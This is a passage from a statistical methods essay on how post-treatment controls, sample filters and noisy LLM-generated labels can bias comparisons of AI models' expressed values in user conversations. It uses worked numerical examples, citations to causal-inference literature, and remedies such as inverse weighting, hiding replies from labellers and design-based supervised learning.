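Random assignment allows a cleaner demonstration because it gives an unbiased estimate to compare with the adjusted one. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, and placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

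Most participants leaned Democratic, and mentioning Trump lowered support for Eid by 0.214 points. The researchers then adjusted for the distance between each participant's own ideology and where they had placed Eid's. This distance was a post-treatment variable because mentioning Trump had changed where participants placed her.

| Analysis | Estimated effect on support |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.214 |
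| Adjusting for ideological distance | −0.057 (not significant) |
| Only people who saw Eid as close to them | +0.257 |
| Only people who saw Eid as further away | −0.460 |

The control had made the groups unlike each other, so Montgomery and colleagues reject reading −0.057 as the direct effect of the endorsement with ideology held fixed. They could check this because they had asked about participants' own ideology before showing the biography. Among people who saw Eid as close to them, those who had read about Trump averaged 4.63 on the ideology scale and the others 3.65. The information about Trump had moved Eid's perceived position from 3.82 to 4.78, so the people who felt close to him were conservative in that group and moderate in the other.

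The same check would work on conversations. An analyst can take conversations in which users expressed the same values and compare the opening messages sent to each model. If users of the warmer model wrote cooler opening messages than users of the other, the analyst is probably comparing different kinds of people because of the control. Where users chose their own model, some of that gap may exist because the models attracted different users, so the analyst should check whether the gap changes when the control is added to the regression.

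A simpler check is to compare the average values users express to each model, but Montgomery and colleagues warn against relying on this. A non-significant difference doesn't prove there is none, although that matters less with 300,000 conversations. Opposite reactions can also cancel out, which a large sample doesn't fix. If model B makes outgoing users warmer and reserved users curter by the same amount, average warmth won't change, but the people who express warmth to B will be more outgoing than those who express it to A.

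Controls of this kind are common even in experiments. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 controlled for a post-treatment variable, used one to select cases, or both. In nine of those 35, the article itself showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

The amount of distortion varies, however. They also reanalysed a laboratory game in which people could help or hinder an authority that punished those who did not contribute to a common pot. Adding post-treatment controls barely changed the main estimate, from −1.055 to −1.053, but halved a smaller and less certain one, from −0.368 to −0.183. The experiment on the judge shows that a reversal can happen with real people, but not how often.

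### Controls measured before the conversation

Labelling only the opening message prevents the model's behaviour in that conversation from affecting the label, but a variable measured beforehand can also be a collider. The usual example is a dispute between Pearl and the statistician Donald Rubin over a study of smoking and lung cancer. Rubin's approach was to adjust for everything measured before the exposure, including whether people wore seat belts. Pearl objected that seat-belt use might depend on people's attitudes towards social norms, which also affect smoking, and on their attitudes towards health, which also affect the risk of cancer. If the two kinds of attitude are unrelated, adjusting for seat-belt use links them and creates a false association between smoking and cancer. This error is called M-bias because its causal diagram is shaped like the letter M.

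The control might be the formality of a conversation's opening message. Someone may write formally out of workplace habit, and their workplace may determine which model they use. They may also write formally because they are upset, and being upset affects the rest of the conversation.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the size of M-bias for linear models with standardised variables. Let *p* and *q* be the effects of the first hidden cause on the exposure and on the control, and *r* and *s* the effects of the second hidden cause on the control and on the outcome. Adjusting for the control then produces a bias of:

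−*pqrs* / (1 − *p*²*q*²)

Because the formula multiplies four effects together, moderate values give a very small bias. It is 0.0016 in size if all four effects are 0.2, and 0.0082 if all four are 0.3. The formula's version for a yes-or-no exposure suggests that, with two equally common models, these biases would become false differences of about 0.003σ and 0.013σ. Both are smaller than 0.08σ, the smallest lean for which Anthropic gave a figure. But M-bias grows quickly as the effects increase, and the first formula gives 0.067 when all four are 0.5.

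Ding and Miratrix also argue that a pure M-structure is rare. The two attitudes behind seat-belt use probably share causes, such as income and family background, in which case leaving out the control also causes bias. They conclude that adjusting for everything measured beforehand is reasonable except in extreme cases.

In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix* (2015), Pearl accepted the mathematics but disputed the conclusion. He calculated that the M-bias a control introduces is about 21% to 33% of the confounding the control is meant to remove when the effects are weak, and 94% to 137% when they are strong. He added that the two biases reinforce each other for some combinations of signs. In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix answered that this requires two hidden causes that tend to occur together but push the control in opposite directions, a pattern they had not found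 in published examples.

A wider search supports parts of both positions. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, tried almost 27 million combinations of effects in a model where the control could be both a collider and a confounder. Adjusting for the control clearly reduced bias in 50% of them, made little difference in 41%, and clearly increased it in 9%, sometimes by a very large amount. These percentages come from a grid of possible values, not from real studies, so they aren't the odds for any particular dataset.

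Unlike the covariate in a pure M-structure, the opening message of a conversation directly affects the reply, which favours adjusting for it. If every effect in Ding and Miratrix's equations is 0.2, including the message's effect on the reply, the bias is 0.008 without adjustment and 0.0016 with it. The risk of M-bias is therefore a weak reason not to adjust for the opening message, but this does not justify adjusting for later messages.

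### Is the confounding worse?

A defender of the usual controls could still argue that collider bias is often weaker than the confounding that remains without them. This general claim has good support. In 2003, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland compared the two in simple causal models and concluded that many forms of collider bias tend to be much smaller than ordinary confounding. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, a review of why obese cancer patients sometimes appear to survive longer than others, cites calculations by Sperrin and colleagues in which collider bias is too small to explain such large reversals.

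Greenland made an exception for variables that the exposure and the outcome both affect, where the bias may often be as large as the bias from confounding. The values a user expresses over a whole transcript come close to that exception, because they are affected by the choice of model and by the model's earlier replies, which are part of the outcome.

In the worked example, suppose again that B's users have a warmer disposition than A's by *g*. With *d* still at 0.6, the unadjusted difference is 0.30 + 1.1*g* and the adjusted difference is −0.02 + 0.3*g*.

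| Disposition gap *g* | Without adjustment | Adjusted for *V* |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

For estimating the total effect of 0.30, adjusting gives the smaller error once *g* is above about 0.23, compared with 0.4 when *d* was zero. The parts of the text that the labels miss create collider bias, but they also add confounding to the unadjusted comparison. In this example the added confounding is larger, which strengthens the defender's reply.

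The adjusted estimate is closer than the unadjusted one to the direct effect of 0.10 in every row except the first, where warm people prefer the colder model and the errors in the unadjusted estimate nearly cancel. In the last row, the adjusted estimate is exactly right, but only because the remaining confounding happens to cancel the collider bias. An analyst with real data could not distinguish this cancellation from a control that had worked properly.

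Collider bias also depends on *a*, the difference between the models in what they draw out of users, and is proportional to it. If *a* were 0.1 instead of 0.4 and *d* were 0.3, the bias would be about 0.01σ, which would hardly matter compared with a lean of 0.17σ.

The direction of the distortion is easier to predict than its size. If Sonnet 4.6's jokes and comfort draw out warmth in its users, adjusting for that warmth treats it as part of their disposition, and Anthropic's published figure understates how much the model leans towards warmth. The error could run the other way for Opus 4.7, because some people may respond to an unprompted warning by insisting that they don't mind the risk. Those who still express caution would then be unusually cautious people, whose messages would get careful replies from any model, so the adjusted figures would exaggerate how cautious Opus 4.7 is.

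## Checking whether the sample filter acts as a hidden control

Filtering the sample can act as a control even when the regression includes none. A filter keeps only conversations that share some feature, such as calling for subjective judgement, and the analyst compares the models within that set. If the models' replies affect which conversations pass, the filter can distort the comparison just as adjusting for user-expressed values can. The filter is easier to overlook because it appears in the description of the data and not in the list of controls.

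*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) shows that many biases with separate names in medicine arise in the same way: researchers study only people selected on something affected by both the exposure and the outcome, or by causes of them. One example is a trial of an HIV drug that does nothing to prevent AIDS. Some patients drop out because of the drug's side effects, and some because they are severely ill. Treated patients who stay therefore tend to be less ill than untreated patients who stay, and the drug appears to work. Random assignment does not prevent this, because patients drop out after they are assigned.

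### The 2025 filter and its inclusion rates

Huang and colleagues filtered out conversations in which values were unlikely to appear. They gave the labelling model the whole transcript and asked whether the assistant was "required to make subjective judgments" to complete the task. Their prompt defined four levels, and they kept the conversations rated in the top two.

| Level | Example from the prompt | Kept? |
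|---|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | "What's the capital of France?" | No |
| 2. Mostly objective | "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" | No |
| 3. Mostly subjective | "How should we structure our microservices?" | Yes |
| 4. Purely subjective | "Should I change careers?" | Yes |

The word "required" suggests that the labeller should judge the request rather than how the model handled it. But the first test in the prompt is whether "the response" can be verified against definitive standards, and the prompt also covers conversations that begin with facts and then move on.

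A model could therefore affect a conversation's level. Suppose someone asks about the symptoms of diabetes. One model lists them and the person leaves, so the conversation stays at level 2 and the filter drops it. Another model lists them and asks what prompted the question. The person replies that their father has diabetes and that they are afraid to see a doctor, and the conversation probably reaches level 3. Similarly, a model that fixes a bug and then suggests redesigning the program could raise a conversation from level 2 to level 3.

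The share of conversations that passed differed greatly between models.

| Sample | Before the filter | After the filter | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample (91% Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 700,000 | 308,210 | 44.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 700,000 | 301,753 | 43.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14,841 | 9,218 | 62.1% |

The margin of error on the Opus figure is less than one point, so the 19-point gap between Opus and 3.7 Sonnet is not due to chance. It could come from what people used the models for, how the models replied, or both. Huang and colleagues connect the gap to usage, citing the academic papers and fiction at the top of Opus's list of tasks. However, that list covers only conversations that passed the filter, so it is weak evidence of what people used Opus for across all conversations.

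If both models had received identical requests, the whole gap would have to come from the replies. A third of the conversations that the filter drops when Sonnet replies (19 of 57 points) would have to become subjective when Opus replies. That is hard to believe, so differences in use probably explain most of the gap. A few points could still come from the replies, and the published totals don't let us separate the two effects.

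Human reviewers checked 90 conversations and agreed with the filter's decision to keep or drop them in 97.8% of cases. This suggests that the filter makes few errors. But the reviewers, like the filter, judged finished conversations, so even a filter that classified every transcript correctly could still depend on what the model did in it.

The 2026 filter is less clear. Anthropic describes the sample as conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, which a labeller could often judge from the opening message. The Decoder describes it as conversations in which Claude had to weigh tradeoffs or make subjective judgements, which is closer to the 2025 prompt. Neither reports what share of each model's conversations passed.

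### Two equally warm models

An invented example shows how much a filter can distort results. Models A and B each have 1,000 conversations that open with a request for advice and 1,000 with a technical question. Both models are warm in 60% of the advice conversations and 20% of the technical ones. The filter keeps all the advice conversations. It keeps only 10% of model A's technical conversations, because A gives short factual answers, but 50% of model B's, because B discusses trade-offs.

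| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warm replies before the filter | 40% | 40% |
| Advice conversations kept | 1,000 (600 warm) | 1,000 (600 warm) |
| Technical conversations kept | 100 (20 warm) | 500 (100 warm) |
| Share of all conversations kept | 55% | 75% |
| Warm replies after the filter | 56.4% | 46.7% |

Model A now looks almost 10 points warmer because the filter removed most of its technical conversations, where warmth is rare. The inclusion rates differ by 20 points, about the same as the real gap between Opus and Sonnet.

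The 10-point difference is what Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, call the "net treatment difference". They imagine a company that offers flexible hours to reduce sick days. The policy may also persuade people with chronic illnesses to stay in their jobs, so the net change in sick days among current staff combines the policy's effect on each person with its effect on who works there. Similarly, if users are randomly assigned to models, the filtered comparison measures how warm "subjective conversations" would be if everyone used B, minus how warm they would be if everyone used A. This is generally not a causal effect, because the two averages cover different conversations. Here, switching models would not change the rate of warm replies to either kind of request.

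The analyst can correct the estimates in this example by stratifying on the opening task. Among the conversations the filter kept, both models are warm in 60% of advice conversations and 20% of technical ones. Giving each type its original weight of one half brings both models back to 40%. This works because users chose the opening task before the model replied, and because, within each model, the filter kept warm and cool technical conversations at the same rate.

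Inverse probability weighting, which Hernán and colleagues recommend for a wider range of cases, gives the same answer here. It counts each technical conversation kept from A ten times and each one kept from B twice, so that the kept conversations also represent the discarded ones. Weighting fails if the filter drops every conversation of a particular kind, because none are left to weight.

### When the filter responds to warmth

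Stratifying by opening task stops working if the warmth of a reply affects whether the filter keeps the conversation. Suppose the labeller marks a technical conversation as personal whenever the reply includes a kind remark. The filter then keeps every warm technical conversation, but still keeps only 10% of the others for A and 50% for B.

| Technical conversations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
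| Warm conversations kept | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Other conversations kept | 80 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Warm share of those kept | 71% | 33% |

The models are still equally warm, but A looks more than twice as warm as B on technical questions. Stratifying also makes the overall error worse, increasing A's lead across all the kept conversations from 12.5 points to 19. This happens because stratifying restores the technical conversations, the ones the filter has distorted, to half of the total.

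Weights based on the opening task fail in the same way. Correct weights would also have to depend on warmth. To calculate them, the analyst would need warmth labels for the discarded conversations, which would make the filter unnecessary.

The problem is milder if the filter responds to warmth identically for both models. Two equally warm models then still look equal, although the size of a real difference can change. For example, if the filter keeps 90% of warm conversations and 30% of the others, true warmth rates of 20% and 40% appear as 43% and 67%. The gap grows from 20 points to 24, but the odds ratio stays at about 2.7. Mathur and Shpitser mention odds ratios as this kind of exception, where an estimate can remain valid even though selection depends on the outcome.

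### Length, user values and response type

Analysts also select conversations in other ways, often to save money or remove uninformative data. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* classifies selection by whether it happens at the start of exposure, during exposure or after the outcome. The same classification is useful for conversations, because the model has more opportunity to affect which ones pass a filter when the filter is applied later.

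| Filter | When selection happens | How the model can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The opening message asks for judgement | Before the first reply | Only through users' habits and expectations |
| The user sends at least three messages | During the conversation | Replies persuade users to stay or leave |
| The user expresses at least one value | During the conversation | Replies draw out values or fail to |
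| The model strongly supports the user | After the reply | The label describes the reply itself |

Requiring a minimum conversation length works like dropout in the HIV trial. Suppose model A makes jokes, and people who dislike them leave after one reply. The users who send three messages to A are then mostly people who enjoy joking, and their playful messages invite more playful replies. With model B, both kinds of user stay. An analyst who studies only longer conversations would find A warmer partly because the sample excludes the people A irritated.

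Requiring at least one user-expressed value would have discarded more than half of the 2025 sample. It would also condition on the same collider as a regression that controls for those values.

The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* reports simulations of a method that uses genetic differences to estimate the effects of risk factors. When the risk factor and a confounder affected selection in the same direction, the method underestimated the risk factor's effect. When they affected selection in opposite directions, the method mildly overestimated the effect, unless the risk factor influenced selection much more strongly than the confounder did, in which case it again underestimated the effect. The share of people selected made little difference, so an analyst should check what a filter responds to even if it keeps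 most of the sample.

Huang and colleagues grouped a separate sample of 641,900 subjective conversations by response type and measured how often Claude and the user expressed the same value in each group. The rate was about 20% for support, 15.3% for reframing, 9.2% for mild resistance and about 1% for strong resistance.

These figures show which labels occur together, but they are poor evidence that supporting a user causes Claude to share the user's values. The prompt defines strong support as reinforcing and building on those values, so a reply that expresses the same value is more likely to get that label. Splitting by response type would be even riskier when comparing models. Opus strongly supported users much more often than 3.7 Sonnet did, so "conversations with strong support" would cover a much larger share of Opus's traffic, possibly including requests that Sonnet would have supported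 only mildly.

The privacy rules that remove very rare values also act as a filter. Three quarters of the AI values in the main sample appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations. That percentage equals about 120 conversations in the 3.7 Sonnet sample but fewer than four in the Opus sample. A rare value could therefore disappear from Opus's results even if both models expressed it equally often.

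### Equal numbers from each model and language

In 2026, Anthropic used stratified sampling, drawing samples of equal size from each model and language. This keeps language from distorting the comparison of models and gives less common languages enough data for a precise estimate.

Using equal numbers of conversations from each model doesn't correct for the filter. Those numbers appear to count only conversations that had already passed, so they don't show how many the team discarded. If the filter kept 43% of one model's conversations and 62% of another's, the team would need about 11,600 from the first and 8,100 from the second to get 5,000 of each. In the example of the two equally warm models, drawing 1,000 of the kept conversations from each would still show about 56% warmth for A and 47% for B.

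Equal sampling across languages leaves requests unbalanced within each language and also changes the population that the averages describe. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* distinguishes between a study sample that doesn't represent the target population and an analysed sample that doesn't represent the study sample. Equal sampling can cause the first problem if readers take the results to describe ordinary use of Claude.ai, and the filter can cause the second.

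Suppose two models differ by 0.4σ in English and by 0.1σ in each of the other 19 languages. With equal weights, the average difference is about 0.12σ. If half of real conversations were in English, the average difference across all of them would be 0.25σ. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each language by its share of real use.

### Comparing what the filter keeps and drops

The easiest check is to report inclusion rates by model. Medical researchers check dropout in a similar way. *Diet and risk of Barrett's oesophagus*, which uses data from a long-running Melbourne study, compares the predicted probability of completing follow-up for people with a body mass index of 20, 25 and 30, with and without adjustment for other characteristics. The researchers reasoned that similar probabilities would suggest little selection bias.

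For conversations, the analyst should also compare inclusion rates within each opening task. If Opus's rate were higher only because its users bring more academic papers and fiction, the difference would disappear among people who opened with similar requests. In the invented example the difference remains, because the filter keeps 10% of A's technical conversations and 50% of B's.

Similar rates don't guarantee a fair comparison, though. A filter could keep 30% of each model's technical conversations, but the ones it keeps could be mostly warm for A and a representative mix for B.

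A better solution is to filter on the opening message alone. Hernán and colleagues note that volunteer bias cannot occur in a trial that assigns treatments only after people have agreed to take part. Similarly, this filter cannot create a false difference if users are randomly assigned to models and write their opening messages without knowing which model they have. When users choose their own models, the M-bias described for opening-message controls is still possible but usually small.

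This filter would lose some relevant conversations. The WildChat conversation in which the user opened with a greeting and then asked for shorter product titles passed the 2025 filter, but nobody could classify it from its first line. The analyst could put such openings in their own category and treat them the same way for every model. Running both filters would also help to explain the gap between Opus and Sonnet. If about 62% of Opus's opening messages and 43% of Sonnet's called for subjective judgement, the gap would come from differences in how people use the two models. If the two rates were nearly equal, it would come from what happened after the opening message.

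When an analyst can see only the kept conversations, the error may be large. In the first invented example, the 900 conversations missing from A could all be warm or all cool, so its true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 76%. B's could be anywhere from 35% to 60%, so the analyst cannot tell from the data alone which model is warmer. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025), in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*, derive narrower limits under assumptions about how strong the selection is. Some of these limits also require the selection probabilities, which analysts can estimate only if they keep a record of what the filter dropped.

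An analyst with access to the discarded conversations can label a random sample of them instead. With 1,000 per model, or all of them where there are fewer, the margin of error would be about 3 points. In the example, the analyst would find warmth in about 20% of each model's discarded conversations. Averaging the rates for kept and discarded conversations, weighted by the number of each, would bring both models back to about 40%. This would also work when the filter responds to warmth.

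## Checking the labels used as controls

An analyst who controls only for what users brought to the conversation still relies on a language model to describe it. The labeller may miss or misread what a user expressed, and this noise means the control removes too little confounding. It may also draw partly on the deployed model's replies when describing the user, which contaminates the control with some of the outcome.

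### Noisy labels leave confounding behind

In the worked example with *d* at 0.6, if users choose their model and disposition *U* averages 0.5 higher among B's users, the unadjusted difference is 0.85. Of this, 0.30 is the true total effect and 0.55 is confounding. An analyst who controlled for a label of the warmth in each opening message would get an estimate of 0.30 if the label measured *U* perfectly.

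A label's reliability is the share of its variation, among users of the same model, that reflects *U* instead of error. With a reliability of *r*:

estimate = 0.30 + 0.55 × (1 − *r*)

| Reliability of the label | Estimate | Confounding that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.355 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.465 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | Half |

Among users with the same noisy score, B's users are still warmer on average than A's, because some of A's users scored too high by chance and some of B's scored too low.

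A yes-or-no label can be accurate and still make a poor control. Suppose 10% of model A's users and 30% of model B's users value directness. Both models give frank replies to 80% of these users and to 20% of everyone else. The models treat each type of user identically, but B looks 12 percentage points franker overall because more of its users value directness. The labeller correctly flags 60% of the users who value directness and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

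| Control | Accuracy of the label | False gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.0 points |
| The label as described | 90% | 6.8 points |
| The label without its false flags | 92% | 5.5 points |
| The label without its misses | 98% | 1.4 points |

Controlling for a label that is right nine times out of ten still leaves more than half of the false gap, nearly all of it because of cases the label misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a study where the label marked the treatment instead of a control. Eliminating the misses in that study removed all of the bias, but eliminating the false positives didn't reduce it.

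The human-value labels in the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues probably miss some values, because the labeling prompt counted only what users stated outright. It found a user value in 45.1% of conversations. The prompt for response type also covered values that a user "strongly implies", and it found user values to respond to in 64.3%. So at least 30% of the conversations with a value to respond to had no user-value label. Some of that gap may be due to false positives from the second prompt, which counted any refusal as strong resistance whether or not the user had expressed a value. Even so, an analyst who used the stricter labels as controls would group many users who had evident values with users who had none.

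Adjusting for task and topic still leaves confounding when the categories are too coarse. If a single category, "help with a problem", had covered both personal advice and contract reviews in the first example of models A and B, adjusting for it would have left the misleading 19-point gap unchanged. The amount of confounding that remains depends on how much the models' users differ within a category. Huang and colleagues sorted tasks at three levels, with 6,745, 458 and 30 categories. With the same levels, a sample the size of Anthropic's 2026 one would have an average of about 15 conversations per model in each category at the finest level and 3,400 at the coarsest. The finest level separates requests best but leaves many categories nearly empty, so the middle level is a sensible starting point. An analyst can then check whether the estimate changes with finer categories.

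### When the reply gets into the user's label

In the earlier example, a person sends the same business plan to two models and gets praise from one and a list of risks from the other. A labeller that sees the praise may decide that the user wanted encouragement, while one that sees the risks may record that the user valued prudence, even though the user typed the same words both times. Unlike the model's influence on later messages, this changes only the label, so it can happen even in a conversation with a single exchange.

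If the label copies the reply's warmth perfectly, conversations with the same label have equally warm replies, so the adjusted difference between any two models is zero. Partial copying removes part of the difference. The next table starts with the opening-message label, which has a reliability of 0.5, and adds to it some of the warmth in the model's replies. The true total effect is 0.30 throughout.

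| Label used as the control | Random assignment | B's users warmer by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| Half the reply's warmth added | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| All the reply's warmth added | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With random assignment, contamination only makes the estimate worse. When users choose their model, letting half the reply's warmth leak into the label brings the estimate close to the truth, but only because noise makes it too large and contamination makes it too small. An analyst who saw 0.27 could not tell that two errors had nearly cancelled.

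A labeller may also judge a user by contrast with the reply. The WildChat user who asked about foreign-exchange trading, for example, may have seemed firmer because the reply was hesitant. If each point of warmth in the replies lowered the user's label by 0.2, the estimate under random assignment would rise slightly, to 0.32. So contamination can exaggerate a difference, although it usually shrinks it.

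A comparison of models also depends on whether the labeller makes the same errors with each of them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a clinical example in which a language model labels which patients suffered an adverse event. If its error rate differs between the treatment and comparison groups, the estimated treatment effect will be biased. Because language models differ in their errors, the estimate will also depend on which one does the labelling. The surrounding text is a particular concern because *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that context effects shifted models' annotations more than five times as far as ambiguity in the concept did.

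Neither paper measured how often a model's reply changes the label for its user. An analyst can measure this by labelling a sample of opening messages alone, then labelling them again with the first reply attached. The user's words are the same both times, so any systematic change in the labels must come from the reply.

### What the validation covered

For the 2025 study, six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They agreed with the user-value labels in 75 of the 80 conversations (93.8%, with a margin of error of 5.6 points) and with the response-type labels in 90.0%. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. For task labels, they relied on an earlier paper's validation of the same procedure.

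These figures suggest that the labels are usually reasonable readings of a transcript, but they are weaker evidence that the labels make good controls. The reviewers thought of values themselves and then judged whether the labeller's list covered them, which is a more lenient test than comparing that list with one written independently. They also read the replies, so a reviewer could make the same mistaken inference about the user as the labeller and count it as agreement. Five disagreements are far too few to show whether errors are more common with one model than with another.

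In the 2026 study, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models compared. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining bias between languages. Translation is a good test of that bias because it changes the language and keeps the content the same. But the translated transcripts still contain the models' replies, so the test can't show whether the replies influenced the labels, or whether Sonnet 4.6 interprets users' messages differently when the replies resemble its own.

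That matters because the published differences between models are small. In the worked example, contamination by half the reply's warmth removed almost a third of the effect under random assignment. The same proportional loss would reduce a lean of 0.17σ to about 0.12σ.

### Hiding the replies and changing the labeller

The simplest remedy for contamination is to keep the replies away from the labeller:

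1. Replace each of the model's replies with a neutral marker, leaving the user's messages in order.
2. Ask for the values that the user expresses, and allow the answer "cannot judge". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends this option for annotation in general.
3. Label a random sample both with and without the replies.
4. Compare the two sets of labels separately for each model. If hiding the replies removes more "warmth" labels from Sonnet 4.6's users than from Opus 4.7's, the original control was partly measuring Sonnet 4.6.

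Some user messages make no sense without the model's previous message. "Yes, the second one" could express a preference for risk or for a shade of blue, depending on what the model had offered. A model that offers more options will get more answers like this, so the analyst should report how many messages the labeller could not judge for each model.

Hiding the replies stops the labeller from copying them, but it doesn't undo their influence on what the user wrote next. Labelling only the opening message avoids both problems, though it captures less about the user. The labeller must then receive only that message, because the rest of the transcript can affect its answer even if it is told to ignore it.

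Using a labelling model from another company guards against errors that a model family shares, such as treating its own tone as neutral. The analyst can relabel a random sample with this second model and check whether the comparison changes. If it does, people need to read the cases the two models labelled differently, because either model could be wrong.

A second labeller can also reduce noise. Averaging two labels, each with a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors, would lower the estimate in the worked example from 0.575 to about 0.48. Economists often use one measure as an instrument for the other, relying only on the variation the two share. In the example, this would recover 0.30 exactly. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) develops a similar correction using multiple measures. However, it requires independent errors, and the errors of two labellers may not be independent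 when both have little information about the writer, as with a five-word message.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Human readers can label a sample, and the analyst can use their labels to correct the regression on the whole dataset. Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei introduced one such method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). Their original version handles labels used as outcomes. Egami and Shin describe the version for independent variables, such as controls, in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026). They warn that ignoring label errors can substantially bias a regression and invalidate its confidence intervals, even when the labels are more than 90% accurate.

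1. Draw a random sample of conversations, giving each a known probability *ρ* of selection.
2. Have people label the control in that sample.
3. Train a model to predict the human label from the machine labels and the other variables, always predicting each conversation from data that exclude it.
4. Work out what each conversation contributes to the regression, correcting that contribution where a human label exists.
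5. Run the regression on the corrected contributions.

The correction in step 4 is:

contribution using the prediction + (*R*/*ρ*) × (contribution using the human label − contribution using the prediction)

*R* is 1 if a person labelled the conversation and 0 if not. With a 1% sample, each human correction is weighted by 100 so that it also represents 99 unlabelled conversations. Averaged over possible samples, the predictions cancel out, and the result is the same regression we would get if people labelled every conversation. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but even bad predictions do not bias it in a large sample. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that precision also depends on whether the analyst keeps the automated labeller's probability for each answer or only its top choice.

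The method corrects the machine labels towards the human labels, so any fault in the human labels remains. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends that people label without seeing the outcome, which here is the model's replies. In a simulation for *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), people labelled a tenth of the documents, but an incomplete written definition left a bias that the correction could not remove even as the machine's error approached zero. Human labels that counted only explicit values would cause the same problem if the model's replies also depend on implied ones.

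Individual values are rare in conversations with Claude, which leaves people few examples to label. Authenticity, the most common user value in 2025, appeared in 3.8% of conversations, so a sample of 3,100 would contain only about 118 cases. It makes more sense to correct a few broad scales, such as warmth, than hundreds of separate values. Privacy is a harder problem, because no human could read the conversations in the 2025 sample. Reviewers did read feedback conversations, but these were not a random sample of the 2025 conversations, so they can't supply the known sampling probabilities that the method needs.

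Egami and Shin's alternative uses at least three imperfect labellers and no human labels. Three yes-or-no labels can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies. The seven unknowns are how common the value really is and, for each labeller, how often it finds the value when it is present and how often it reports the value when it is absent. If the labellers' errors are independent, the analyst can solve for all seven and correct the regression. With a fourth labeller, there are more independent frequencies than unknowns, so the analyst can test that assumption.

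Three versions of Claude would probably share too many errors. Egami and Shin recommend labellers from different model families, and they allow for errors with a common cause, such as the length or difficulty of the text, if the analyst measures that cause. A company could run the extra labellers without sending conversations elsewhere by using models with downloadable weights. The labellers still should not see the replies, because three labellers that all infer the user's values from the same reply would agree for the wrong reason.

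### Discovering categories before estimating effects

Analysts often build their task and topic categories from the conversations they plan to compare. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* why this is a problem even in a randomised experiment. They use the term "codebook" for the rule that turns a text into a category or score. If the analyst derives the codebook from the same data, it depends on which people happened to receive which treatment.

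In their example, two people would write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not. Two others would write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. If the experiment treats only the first two, the analyst sees only morals and immigration and creates two categories. If it treats one person from each pair, all four subjects appear. The measure for one person therefore depends on which of the others are treated. The analyst may also unintentionally pick the categories that happen to show an effect.

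When the data are conversations, a model's replies can shape the categories used as controls. If model B often turns job questions into talk about fear of failure, an algorithm that groups whole transcripts may produce a "career anxiety" category made up mostly of B's conversations. If the data had included more of model A's conversations, the same algorithm might have put all the job conversations under "career advice".

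Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data:

1. Divide the conversations at random, half for discovery and half for estimation, unless there is a reason to prefer another split.
2. Build the categories in the discovery half, revise them as often as necessary, and read examples to check that the names fit.
3. Fix the codebook and the plan for the analysis.
4. Apply both to the other half once, and revise nothing afterwards.

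Halving the sample adds little random error in a large study. In Anthropic's 2026 study, it would raise the random error in each model's average from about 0.003σ to 0.0044σ. That study already took its list of 339 values from the 2025 data, so the list didn't depend on the conversations it compared. But according to the paper, it derived the four axes from those same conversations.

Splitting the data does not fix a bad label. If the labeling prompt lets the models' replies affect the labels for user values, it does so in both halves, and categories discovered from whole transcripts still reflect what the models did. If the categories will be used as controls, the analyst should therefore discover them from opening messages in the first half and apply them to opening messages in the second.

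## Choosing the adjustment and reporting how far it can be trusted

When users choose their own model, the analyst has to adjust for differences between the users without also adjusting for the model's effects on them. To estimate the total effect, this means adjusting only for information from before the model's first reply. Estimating the direct effect also requires information from later messages, and controlling for that information in an ordinary regression often distorts the estimate.

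### Adjusting for what came before the first reply

*Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) offers a rule for analysts who don't know the full causal diagram. They control for every variable that precedes the exposure and affects the exposure, the outcome or both, except those known to affect only the exposure. They also control for proxies for unmeasured common causes. For conversations, the rule selects only a few variables.

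| Control | Reason to include it | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| The user's plan | Determines which models are on offer, and subscribers may bring different work | Magnifies bias if it affects only the choice of model |
| Language | Affects the replies and perhaps the choice of model | Take it from the opening message |
| Date | Requests change with the news and the seasons | Magnifies bias if it only marks a change of default model |
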